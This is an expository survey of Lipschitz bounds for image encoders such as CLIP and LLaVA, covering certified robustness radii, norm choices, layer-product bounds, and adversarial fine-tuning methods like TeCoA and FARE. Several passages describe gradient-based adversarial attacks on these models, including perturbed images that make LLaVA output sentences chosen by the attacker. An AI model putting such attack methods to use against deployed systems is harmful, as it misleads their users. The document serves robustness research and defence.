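# How Lipschitz bounds on encoders relate input perturbations to embedding perturbations

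## Lipschitz constants, encoders and certified radii

An encoder is the part of a machine-learning model that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The rest of the model uses only the embedding, so a change to the input can alter the model's answer only if it changes the embedding. The encoder's Lipschitz constant limits how much the embedding can change. It is the smallest number L such that any two inputs a distance d apart have embeddings at most L × d apart.

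Lipschitz constants are named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a mathematician at Bonn. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, traces the inequality to his 1864 study of Fourier series. Machine-learning researchers took it up because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person may not notice, but enough to change a model's output. Given a bound on how far an embedding can move, researchers can calculate how much an input can change provably without changing the output. The calculation is short, but finding a bound small enough to be useful is hard, and much of the disagreement in the field is about whether and how it can be done.

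### Two encoder designs

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), which has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors of the same dimension. It is trained on batches of N images with their captions. According to *Generative Models* (2026), the model compares every image in the batch with every caption to make an N × N table of similarities, and training raises the entries for true pairs and lowers the others.

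The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product. The cosine also determines the Euclidean distance between unit vectors u and v, through ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). An image embedding that moves by 0.3 therefore has a cosine of 0.955 with its old position. It can't move by more than 2, the diameter of the unit sphere, so an upper bound of 5 on its movement is uninformative.

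To classify an image with CLIP, a user supplies the class names as text. The text encoder embeds them, and the model picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. The 2021 paper interprets the text embeddings as the weights of a linear classifier, which makes the sensitivity of this last step easy to work out. Almost all the difficulty in analysing CLIP's sensitivity is in the encoders. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) writes the score of class j as α⟨z(x), p_j⟩, where z(x) is the image embedding, p_j the text embedding and α a fixed scale factor, and shows that the score is Lipschitz in p_j with constant α. The formula is symmetric in the two embeddings, so moving z(x) by 0.3 also changes any class score by at most 0.3α.

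LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) feeds the output of an image encoder to a language model. The original design, in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), passes an image through CLIP's image encoder, multiplies the resulting vectors by a trained matrix W, and gives them to the language model Vicuna as if they were a sequence of words. W is called the connector because it maps CLIP's vectors into the space of Vicuna's word vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a version in which the connector is a small neural network and the CLIP encoder is frozen, so its weights don't change during training.

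According to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), LLaVA divides an image into 576 patches, and its encoder outputs one vector for each. The connector maps these vectors to 576 "visual tokens", which enter the language model alongside the embeddings of the user's text. One natural way to measure how far the whole set of vectors moves is to stack them into a single long vector. If each of the 576 vectors moves by 0.1, the stacked vector moves by 0.1 × √576 = 2.4, so a bound for one patch differs from a bound for the whole image.

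### Measuring a change

A norm measures a vector's size, and three are common in this field. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

The same perturbation can have very different sizes in different norms. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, run some of their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey-scale pixels. Each input is a vector of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 0.01 in ℓ∞, 0.28 in ℓ2 and 7.84 in ℓ1. Changing a single pixel by 0.28 gives a perturbation of size 0.28 in all three norms, which is equal to the first in ℓ2 but 28 times as large in ℓ∞.

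A Lipschitz constant therefore means little unless its norms are stated. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a systematic review, defines a constant for each pair of input and output norms. For example, the identity map, which returns its input unchanged, has a constant of 1 when both norms are ℓ2. On 784-pixel inputs, its constant is 28 with ℓ∞ on the input and ℓ2 on the output. From here on, both norms are ℓ2 unless stated otherwise.

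This doesn't apply directly to raw text, because text is discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. One option is to measure changes to the token vectors inside the model. Luo and colleagues describe another, the Levenshtein distance, which is the minimum number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. It is a metric, so it can serve as the input distance in the Lipschitz definition.

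### The constant, and a matrix with two stretch factors

Write f for the encoder. Its global Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. One bad pair anywhere in the input space is enough to make L large.

The matrix diag(3, 0.5) is a toy encoder that multiplies the first coordinate of a two-number input by 3 and the second by 0.5. Its Lipschitz constant is 3, so an input change of length 0.1 moves the embedding by at most 0.3. Changing only the first coordinate by 0.1 moves the embedding by the full 0.3, while changing only the second by 0.1 moves it by 0.05. A change of length 0.1 split equally between the two coordinates moves it by about 0.215. A constant of 3 therefore means that some input changes triple in size, or come arbitrarily close to tripling for some nonlinear encoders, but it doesn't determine how much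 a particular change grows or shrinks.

The number 0.5 has a role of its own. For this matrix the embedding always moves by at least half as much as the input, whatever the direction. In general an expansion lower bound is a number m such that

m ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

for all x and y. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, treat L as a function's maximal sensitivity and m as its minimal sensitivity, and call a function bi-Lipschitz when it has both, with m above zero. A positive m means that two different inputs never share an embedding, so that in principle one can recover the input from the embedding. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) adds that the largest such m fixes the constant of the inverse map, which is 1/m. That checks out here: the inverse of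 diag(3, 0.5) is diag(1/3, 2), and its constant is 2.

Most encoders have no positive lower Lipschitz constant m because they compress their inputs. The MNIST encoder of Khan and colleagues maps 784 numbers to 16, and no continuous map between spaces of those dimensions can give every input a different embedding. As a simpler example, the matrix diag(3, 0) erases the second coordinate but still has a Lipschitz constant of 3.

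### Local constants and the Jacobian

A neural network, unlike a matrix, stretches some parts of input space more than others, so a single global constant may describe a region that no real image comes near. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity computed only over pairs of inputs in a neighbourhood of one input. For example, x² has no global constant because its slope grows without limit, but its constant is 2 between 0 and 1 and 20 between 0 and 10. Standard dot-product attention, the core operation of transformers, also has local constants but no global one. Khan and colleagues use the term differently, calling an encoder locally L-Lipschitz around x when the inequality holds between x and every other input, however distant.

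Local Lipschitz constants can be computed from the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of partial derivatives of each embedding coordinate with respect to each input coordinate. For a very small change δ, f(x + δ) is close to f(x) + J(x)δ, so the embedding changes by approximately J(x)δ. The most a matrix can stretch a vector is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. For example, diag(3, 0.5) has singular values 3 and 0.5, so it stretches vectors by at most a factor of 3. The spectral norm of J(x) is therefore the encoder's greatest rate of change at x.

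For larger changes, the encoder stretches each small segment of the straight line from x to y by at most the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian along that line. The embedding therefore moves by at most that norm times ‖x − y‖. *RecurJac* (2018), which presents an algorithm for bounding Jacobians, accordingly gives the local Lipschitz constant over a region as the maximum of the Jacobian's norm over that region. The argument requires the line to stay inside the region, as it does in a ball. Networks that use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have no derivative at some points. Luo and colleagues handle these points with a generalised gradient, built from the limits of the derivatives at nearby points.

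### Constants multiply

If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then running f and then g gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − y‖.

The constant of the combination is therefore at most the product of the two constants. This rule makes deep networks tractable by reducing a question about the whole network to questions about its layers. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, and ReLU's is 1. The sigmoid activation has constant 1/4, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, has constant 1/2. Luo and colleagues give these two values as corrections to earlier papers, which had put both at 1. A residual block, which adds a layer's output back to that layer's input, has a constant of at most 1 plus the layer's own.

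Both encoder designs can be split into stages in the same way. For LLaVA's original linear connector, the constant from pixels to visual tokens is at most the image encoder's constant times the spectral norm of W. CLIP's last stage rescales the output to length 1, so a bound on the raw output is not yet a bound on the embedding used in the cosine. Rescaling divides small changes by at least 10 when the vector has length 10, but can multiply them by 10 when it has length 0.1.

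The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is only an upper bound, and it can be loose. Suppose a network applies diag(3, 0.5) and then diag(0.5, 3). Each layer has constant 3, so the product is 9, but the combination multiplies both coordinates by 1.5, so its true constant is 1.5. The product is too large because it doesn't account for the second layer shrinking the direction that the first one stretches. Computing the true constant is rarely feasible, since the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, as Khan and colleagues note. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) instead bounds it from above by the product of the layers' spectral norms and from below by the largest Jacobian norm at a sample of inputs.

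### From input to embedding and back

Suppose someone may change the input by any δ of size at most ε, the input budget. The definition of L gives at once

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖ ≤ Lε.

This is the forward conversion. With diag(3, 0.5) and a budget of 0.1, the embedding stays within 0.3 of where it began. (The points it can actually reach form an ellipse with half-axes 0.3 and 0.05, which covers a sixth of the disc that the bound allows.)

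The backward conversion turns a safe radius around an embedding into a safe radius around the input. Suppose the rest of the system gives the same answer for every embedding within r of f(x). An input change δ with ‖δ‖ at most r/L moves the embedding by at most L × r/L = r, so the answer stays the same. Khan and colleagues prove this as a theorem in a couple of lines and concede that it is "somewhat trivial". They also build a classifier on it, which shows where r might come from. The classifier keeps one prototype image per class and assigns each input to the prototype with the nearest embedding. Say an input's embedding lies 0.8 from the correct prototype and 2.0 from the closest wrong one. A movement of t can lengthen the first distance by at most t and shorten the second by at most t, so no movement below 0.6 can reverse their order. This gives r = 0.6, and an encoder with L = 3 then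 gives a safe input radius of 0.2. For a network that outputs class scores, the margin between the top two scores can be used in the same way.

Shrinking L does not necessarily enlarge the safe radius, because the radius is the ratio r/L and r can shrink too. Dividing the toy encoder's output by 3 gives diag(1, 1/6), which has L = 1. Every distance between embeddings shrinks by the same factor, so r falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the safe radius stays at 0.2. Khan and colleagues warn that lowering L also tends to lower r in their own training method.

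More importantly, r/L is only a lower bound on the true safe radius, the largest radius within which the answer stays the same. For the earlier encoder diag(3, 0.5), r = 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.1. If the rest of the system changes its answer when the first embedding coordinate moves by more than 0.3, an input change just over 0.1 can change the answer, so the bound is exact. If the answer instead changes only when the second coordinate moves by more than 0.3, the input has to change by more than 0.6, so the true safe radius is six times as large with the same L and r.

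The expansion lower bound limits this gap. If some input produces an embedding at distance r where the answer changes, that input is at most r/m from x, so the true safe radius is between r/L and r/m, or between 0.1 and 0.6 in the example. If m = 0, there is no upper bound, and the true radius may exceed the certified one by any factor.

Local constants tighten the bound, but a constant that holds only within distance ρ of x can certify a radius of at most ρ, even when r/L is larger. For example, suppose the encoder is x², evaluated at x = 1, and the rest of the system tolerates an output change of r = 1. Within 0.1 of that point, the local constant is 2.2, so r/L is about 0.45. A radius of 0.45 is unsafe because 1.45² is more than 2.1, and the output can't exceed 2. The certified radius is the smaller of ρ and r/L, which is 0.1. Widening the neighbourhood to 0.5 raises the constant to 3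 but increases the certified radius to 0.33. The true safe radius is about 0.41.

### Robust and certifiable

A certified radius at an input x is a perturbation size below which the output provably does not change. Brau and colleagues distinguish robustness from certifiability. A model is robust at x if small perturbations do not change its output, and certifiable at x if a computation on the model can establish a non-zero radius there. Neither property implies the other. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivially certifiable because a formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but it is not usefully robust if those distances are tiny.

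During training, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each image and penalise the encoder whenever the embedding moves more than L times as far as the image. On MNIST, this encoder combined with the prototype classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under a strong attack that could change every pixel by up to 0.20, while the models without the penalty essentially collapsed. But the penalty covers only the sampled pairs, and other pairs may stretch by more than a factor of L. The ratio r/L is therefore not a certified radius here, and the paper describes its robustness as empirical.

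One could also check robustness exactly for each input, but for ReLU networks that problem is NP-complete, according to Brau and colleagues, which makes it impractical for large networks in anything like real time. With a known Lipschitz constant L, certifying a classifier's output takes a single run of the model, though the certified radius may be too small. Averaging a model's outputs over Gaussian noise can also provide a certificate without the original network's Lipschitz constant, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

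A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true safe radius, while a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.6 and the certificate is 0.1, the radius is at least 0.1 and below 0.6. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is safe at that size, since a better attack may exist. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified ball. For this reason, the usual summary figure is certified robust accuracy at ε, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which it can also certify a radius of at least ε.

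## The case that encoders amplify small input changes

A certified radius is a safe distance between embeddings divided by the encoder's Lipschitz constant, so the radius is useful only when the constant is small. The constant probably isn't small in ordinary trained encoders, and evidence for this goes back to the paper that coined the term "adversarial example". Attacks on CLIP's image encoder indicate that its constant is well above 1.

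### Layer bounds in AlexNet

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) computes a Lipschitz bound for each layer of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. For a fully connected layer, the bound is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and a Fourier transform splits this operation into many small matrices, one for each spatial frequency. The layer's bound is the largest singular value of any of these matrices. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as ReLU does, so neither increases the network's overall bound.

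The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones. By the product rule, the eight layers together can amplify a change in the pixels by a factor of at most about 793,000 in the class scores. The bound for the embedding, which is the input to the last layer, is about 198,000. These products leave out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which have their own constants.

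Szegedy and colleagues point out that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds don't imply that they exist. They did find such examples, by searching for the smallest change to each image, in ℓ2, that would make AlexNet output a label they chose. Over 64 images, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In the paper's illustration, AlexNet classifies every altered photograph as an ostrich.

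### Growth across layers

Modest stretching at each layer can produce a large effect at the end. If a change grows by a factor of 1.5 in each of eight layers, it ends up about 26 times its original size. This growth requires each layer to map the direction it stretches to one that the next layer also stretches. Layers can fail to line up in this way, as diag(3, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 3) did.

The chain rule gives an attacker the gradient of the final output with respect to every pixel. That gradient already accounts for what each layer does to the output of the one before, so the attacker doesn't have to work out the alignment layer by layer. Following the gradient for a number of small steps leads to input changes whose effect persists through the whole network, if any exist.

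Ordinary training does little to remove such directions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that the usual objective rewards correct answers on the training data but doesn't require the function to be stable around them. Initialization doesn't help either, because engineers choose a network's initial weights to keep the signal's variance roughly constant from layer to layer. According to Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, this choice is incompatible with small gradients, but much smaller initial weights would make the signal vanish and deep networks impossible to train. They also found that continuing to train after the training loss had stopped falling could add some test accuracy but made the gradients considerably larger.

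### Why random noise is so much weaker

Encoders amplify small input changes only in particular directions. If they amplified every small change, they would be useless on ordinary photographs, which are full of sensor noise and compression errors.

Szegedy and colleagues compared deliberate changes with random noise on MNIST digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, deliberate changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) made it misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

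Much of the gap between the effects of random and worst-case changes comes from the difference in dimension between input and embedding. Suppose an encoder maps a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, to an embedding of 512 numbers. Its Jacobian has at most 512 non-zero singular values, so for very small changes, at most 512 independent input directions move the embedding. A random change spreads its length evenly over all 150,528 directions, so nearly all of it lies in directions that have almost no effect on the embedding. Its root-mean-square effect is at most √(512/150,528), or about one seventeenth, of the effect of the worst change with the same length. It reaches that limit only if the encoder stretches all 512 directions equally. If the encoder stretches a few directions much more than the rest, the gap is wider.

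So an encoder can pass many random-noise tests and still have a large Lipschitz constant. Training on noisy images doesn't help much for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one kind of network on MNIST in several ways and then attacked it with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. The ordinary version misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Versions trained with random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. A version trained on deliberately altered images misclassified 17.9%.

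### Accumulation over many pixels

The same 2014 paper offered an explanation of adversarial examples that doesn't require a deep network. It considers a linear output w·x, where x is the image and w is a vector of weights. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the output increases most when values with positive weights rise by ε and those with negative weights fall by ε. These changes all raise the output, by a total of ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. The total effect therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each pixel stays at ε.

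The numbers for an ordinary image are striking. Let w be a typical random vector of ℓ2 length 1 with 150,528 entries, whose average absolute value is then about 0.00206. Let ε be 4/255, or 0.0157. The output can move by

0.0157 × 0.00206 × 150,528 ≈ 4.9.

If the signs of the pixel changes are random instead, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical movement is ε times the length of w, or about 0.016. Every pixel value changes by the same amount in both cases, but the effect differs by a factor of about 310. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible, and changes of 4/255 as something a user might notice when paying close attention.

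For a classifier that decides by the sign of w·x, such a movement changes the decision for any image whose score is below 4.9 in absolute value. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the general condition in ℓ2, which is that a small perturbation is enough whenever |w·x| is much smaller than the length of w. The true class must also stay the same, which it does when the image is further from the true class boundary than from the classifier's boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction.

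However, this example shows no amplification if the input is measured in ℓ2. The map w·x then has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 4/255 × √150,528, or 6.1, and the output moves by only 4.9. Changing every value of a large image by 1.6% of its range moves the image a long way in Euclidean distance, even if nobody can see the change. If the input is measured in ℓ∞, the same map has a constant of about 310.

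This is a problem for certification. An encoder with an ℓ2 constant of 1 may still move its embedding by up to 6.1 under a budget of 4/255 per value. CLIP's rescaled embeddings are never more than 2 apart, so a global ℓ2 bound doesn't constrain them at this budget unless L is below about 0.33.

### Does a larger image make an encoder more fragile?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the damage εmn grows like √n, where n is the number of inputs, because the usual initial weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Doubling the side of the image to 448 pixels quadruples n. For a weight vector that still has length 1, the shift of 4.9 then rises to about 9.7. If the average weight stayed the same, the shift would grow in proportion to n and reach about 19.

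They prove that the same growth holds for whole ReLU networks with random weights, whether convolutional or fully connected. As in the linear example, the ℓ2 length of a perturbation with a fixed limit per pixel grows with the size of the image, while the ℓ2 length of each class score's gradient doesn't depend on it. The theorems apply to networks before training and leave out residual connections, which transformers use.

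To see what training does, the researchers enlarged the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, a standard photograph dataset, to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained similar networks at each size. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, which predicts the damage from a small ℓ∞ attack, still grew in proportion to √n, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. When they trained on images altered by increasingly strong attacks, the growth flattened and finally disappeared, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

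The flattening means that high dimension doesn't force an encoder to be fragile. The enlarged images contain no new information. When each pixel becomes four copies, a network can divide the old weight equally among them. The sum of the absolute weights then stays the same, and so does the largest change that an ℓ∞ perturbation of a given size can cause. Ordinary training seems not to find this solution, while adversarial training moves towards it. The experiment therefore supports a claim about how networks usually turn out, but not a general law about large images.

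Researchers also dispute whether the 2014 linear explanation applies to deep networks. A ReLU network is linear within each of a vast number of small regions, and the explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this with an algorithm that divides the straight line between two inputs into the exact segments on which the network is linear. The line to the adversarial image crossed many regions, significantly more than lines in random directions did, so the paper concludes that the assumption is false.

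That counts against the explanation as originally stated. It weakens the broader case for amplification less, since a change that passes through many linear pieces can still grow in each of them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, across many networks trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways, the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly. The two findings are compatible if the slope changes only a little from one region to the next, but this is a guess because they come from different networks and attacks. The argument about accumulation is exact for one linear layer but only a first approximation for an encoder.

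### Measured shifts in CLIP

Schlarmann and colleagues directly measured how far small input changes can move CLIP's embeddings. They used CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, a transformer that cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. For each of 500 ImageNet images, they ran 100 gradient-guided steps to search for the perturbation that moved the embedding furthest while changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 (an ℓ∞ bound). The mean squared ℓ2 distance between the original and attacked embeddings was 903.8, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 30.

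This gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of CLIP's encoder. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the changes to the 224 × 224 images had an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1. The average squared distance between embeddings was large enough that at least one embedding must have moved by 30 or more. The encoder therefore stretched at least one change by a factor of 4.9 or more, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 4.9. Better attacks can only raise this bound. The AlexNet product, by contrast, is an upper bound, and the true constant may be far below it.

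The figure of 4.9 measures movement in CLIP's output before rescaling to length 1, so it depends on the units of the embedding. Accuracy shows that the movement is large enough to cause wrong answers. Without an attack, the encoder correctly classified 74.9% of ImageNet images and an average of 73.1% across 13 other datasets. Under attacks of 2/255, both figures fell to 0.0%.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares LLaVA-1.5's visual vectors for clean and attacked images after the connector, using cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on units. The average was 0.53, an angle of about 58 degrees. For vectors of length 1, that would be a distance of 0.97, nearly half the largest possible. This figure combines the effects of the encoder and the connector, so it can't be attributed to the encoder alone. The attacks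 in the study's main experiments stay within 4/255 or 8/255 in ℓ∞, which correspond to ℓ2 lengths of 9.1 and 18.3 at the CLIP encoder's input size of 336 × 336 pixels.

Other evidence points to the encoder more directly. OpenFlamingo, another system that answers questions about images, uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but connects it to a different language model in a different way. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images for OpenFlamingo and showed them to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, fell from 115.5 to 25.5. When they showed OpenFlamingo images made for LLaVA, its score fell from 79.7 to 8.3. When they gave LLaVA an encoder trained to resist attacks, the images made for OpenFlamingo lowered its score little or not at all. Since the encoder is the main part the two systems share, the images most likely work by disrupting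 the encoder. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also cites a number of studies in which successful attacks came with large distortions of the embedding.

### Training the shift down

Training encoders differently reduces the shift. This is some of the best evidence that the sensitivity is a property of the weights and is not inevitable.

The usual method is adversarial fine-tuning. At each step, the training program searches for a small change to the image that makes the encoder do badly, then adjusts the weights to improve the encoder's performance on the changed image. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced for CLIP, uses classification as the task. It keeps the text embeddings of the ImageNet class names fixed and trains the image encoder to pick the right one under attack. Schlarmann and colleagues tested Mao's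 own model, a smaller CLIP encoder trained with changes of 1/255. Under attacks of that size, its average accuracy on datasets outside ImageNet was 38.2%, up from 0.3% for the original encoder. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 64.1% to 50.3%.

They trace the loss to two features of the method. The encoder learns to be stable only with respect to the ImageNet class names, so its embeddings may become distorted for everything else. Training also does not control the length of an embedding, because classification uses cosine similarity. This matters for systems such as LLaVA that use the vectors without rescaling them.

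Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses no class names or labels. For each image x, it searches within the perturbation budget for the changed image z whose new embedding φ(z) lies furthest from the original CLIP embedding φ₀(x), then trains the new encoder φ to reduce the squared distance ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖². This pulls the embeddings of both clean and attacked images towards the original clean embedding, so other systems can use the new encoder without being retrained. Two passes over ImageNet were enough, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP.

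The table gives the results of Schlarmann and colleagues for the larger ViT-L/14 encoder. The superscript is the training budget in units of 1/255. Distances are mean squared distances from the original CLIP embedding of the clean image, with attacks of 4/255. Accuracies are averages over the 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Encoder | Distance, clean | Distance, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
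|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA² | 236.9 | 301.9 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE² | 32.7 | 103.9 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 292.7 | 335.0 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE⁴ | 47.6 | 81.9 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

For the fine-tuned encoders, the distances are measured from CLIP's embedding rather than the encoder's own, so they don't show how far an attack moves the embedding. Most of TeCoA⁴'s 335.0 is present without any attack. FARE⁴'s embeddings typically lie about 7 from CLIP's clean ones before an attack and about 9 after it. If the search came close to the worst case, the triangle inequality therefore limits the movement under attack to about 16, compared with 30 for CLIP.

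A smaller distance also doesn't guarantee more robust classification. FARE² stays much closer to the original embeddings than TeCoA² does, yet it classifies fewer images correctly at 4/255. The outcome depends on how far the embedding moves relative to its margin, and TeCoA trains for the margin directly. This is the same comparison as the ratio r/L, with measured movement in place of L.

These results are from 2024, and attacks have since become stronger. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE⁴ at LLaVA's resolution, built it into LLaVA-1.5, and tested the whole system against an ensemble of attacks at 8/255. Average accuracy on four sets of questions about images fell from 48.5% to 14.2% under attack. With the original CLIP encoder, it fell from 54.6% to 0%. They also tested AdPO, a 2025 method that trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean images and reject adversarial ones. AdPO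 improved on FARE⁴, but its robustness to the ensemble was about as limited.

The best results came from encoders trained adversarially from the start on web-scale image–text pairs. One, the same size as CLIP's ViT-L/14, scored 51.9% on clean images and 25.9% under the ensemble attack. When the researchers also trained LLaVA's connector and language model on attacked images, the clean score fell to 49.4% and the score under attack rose to 30.2%. In this system, the cosine between clean and attacked visual vectors was about 0.95, which is an angle of about 18 degrees, compared with 58 degrees in the ordinary system.

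Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's weakness to its requirement that embeddings stay near CLIP's. That may be part of the cause, but the better encoders also had far more adversarial training on far more varied data. An encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, with no tie to CLIP, did worse than FARE⁴ (10.1% under the ensemble attack). That encoder was smaller, so the result doesn't settle the cause, but dropping the requirement is evidently not enough.

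A negative result from the same study better shows where the problem lies. The researchers applied adversarial training to LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, adjusting the connector and the language model. Accuracy on clean images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the ensemble attack stayed at zero. At least with this method, the connector and language model couldn't learn to undo what the encoder had done to the image.

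### Why lower measured shifts are not certificates

Adversarial training penalises the changes that a short search (ten steps in FARE) finds on the training images. It does not limit the effect of changes that the search missed, or the encoder's behaviour around new images. The problem with new images occurs in practice, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients remained much larger on test images than on training images even after adversarial training.

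Evaluations rely on searches too, and their results depend on how hard the attacker tries. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA, with the ordinary encoder, output exact sentences they had chosen, using changes of 2/255. They succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 steps and in all cases with 10,000 steps, so stopping at 500 would have overstated the system's robustness. With the FARE⁴ encoder, 10,000 steps never succeeded, even at 4/255. That is encouraging, but it comes from 150 attempts with one kind of attack.

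Later tests of FARE⁴ showed the same dependence on the attacker's effort. Malik and colleagues measured an average caption score at 8/255 of 39.0 under a single search and 13.0 under the ensemble. Xia and colleagues saw an even steeper fall in a CLIP encoder protected with added noise and a denoising module. For perturbations of ℓ2 size 8, the attacked image's embedding kept a cosine above 0.5 with the clean image's in 79.8% of cases under a standard gradient attack and in 5.4% under one that adapts its step size.

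## The case that a Lipschitz constant is only an upper limit

Some small input changes move CLIP's embeddings a long way, but neither those examples nor a large Lipschitz constant shows that a typical small change does. The constant is the largest ratio of embedding change to input change over all pairs of inputs, and it may reflect inputs or directions that hardly ever occur. For large networks, researchers usually have only an upper bound on the constant, which may be far above its true value.

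To illustrate the second problem, suppose a function of one variable is flat except on an interval of width 0.0001, where it rises linearly by 0.1. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, but no input change can move its output by more than 0.1. The constant limits the rate of change, and a high rate over a very short distance may produce only a small total change.

### Why multiplying layer norms overestimates

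In a ReLU network, each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. The Jacobian of a network with K linear layers is therefore

J(x) = W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D_1 W_1,

where the W's are the weight matrices and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on at x and a 0 for every unit that is off. The product bound multiplies the spectral norms of the W's and counts each D as 1. This is exact only if the layers' worst directions, the ones they stretch most, line up all the way through the network.

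Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated how much the bound can be lowered when the directions that successive layers stretch most are unrelated. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The ReLUs between layers can improve the alignment by switching off coordinates that work against it, but even the best choice gives an overlap of only 1/π, or about 0.32. If each layer also has one stretch factor far above its others, each set of ReLUs lowers the bound by a factor of about π, or about 97 in total for five linear layers with four sets of ReLUs between them. Trained layers are not independent and often have several large stretch factors, so Scaman and Virmaux treat this as a best case for tightening the bound.

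They also trained small networks with 20 units per layer and only two inputs, so a grid search over the inputs comes close to the true constant. The table compares this estimate with the product of norms and with SeqLip, their upper bound, which uses the worst on–off pattern between each pair of neighbouring layers.

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
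| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound is about 5 times too large with four layers and about 1,100 times too large with ten. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) therefore calls it meaningless for networks with many layers.

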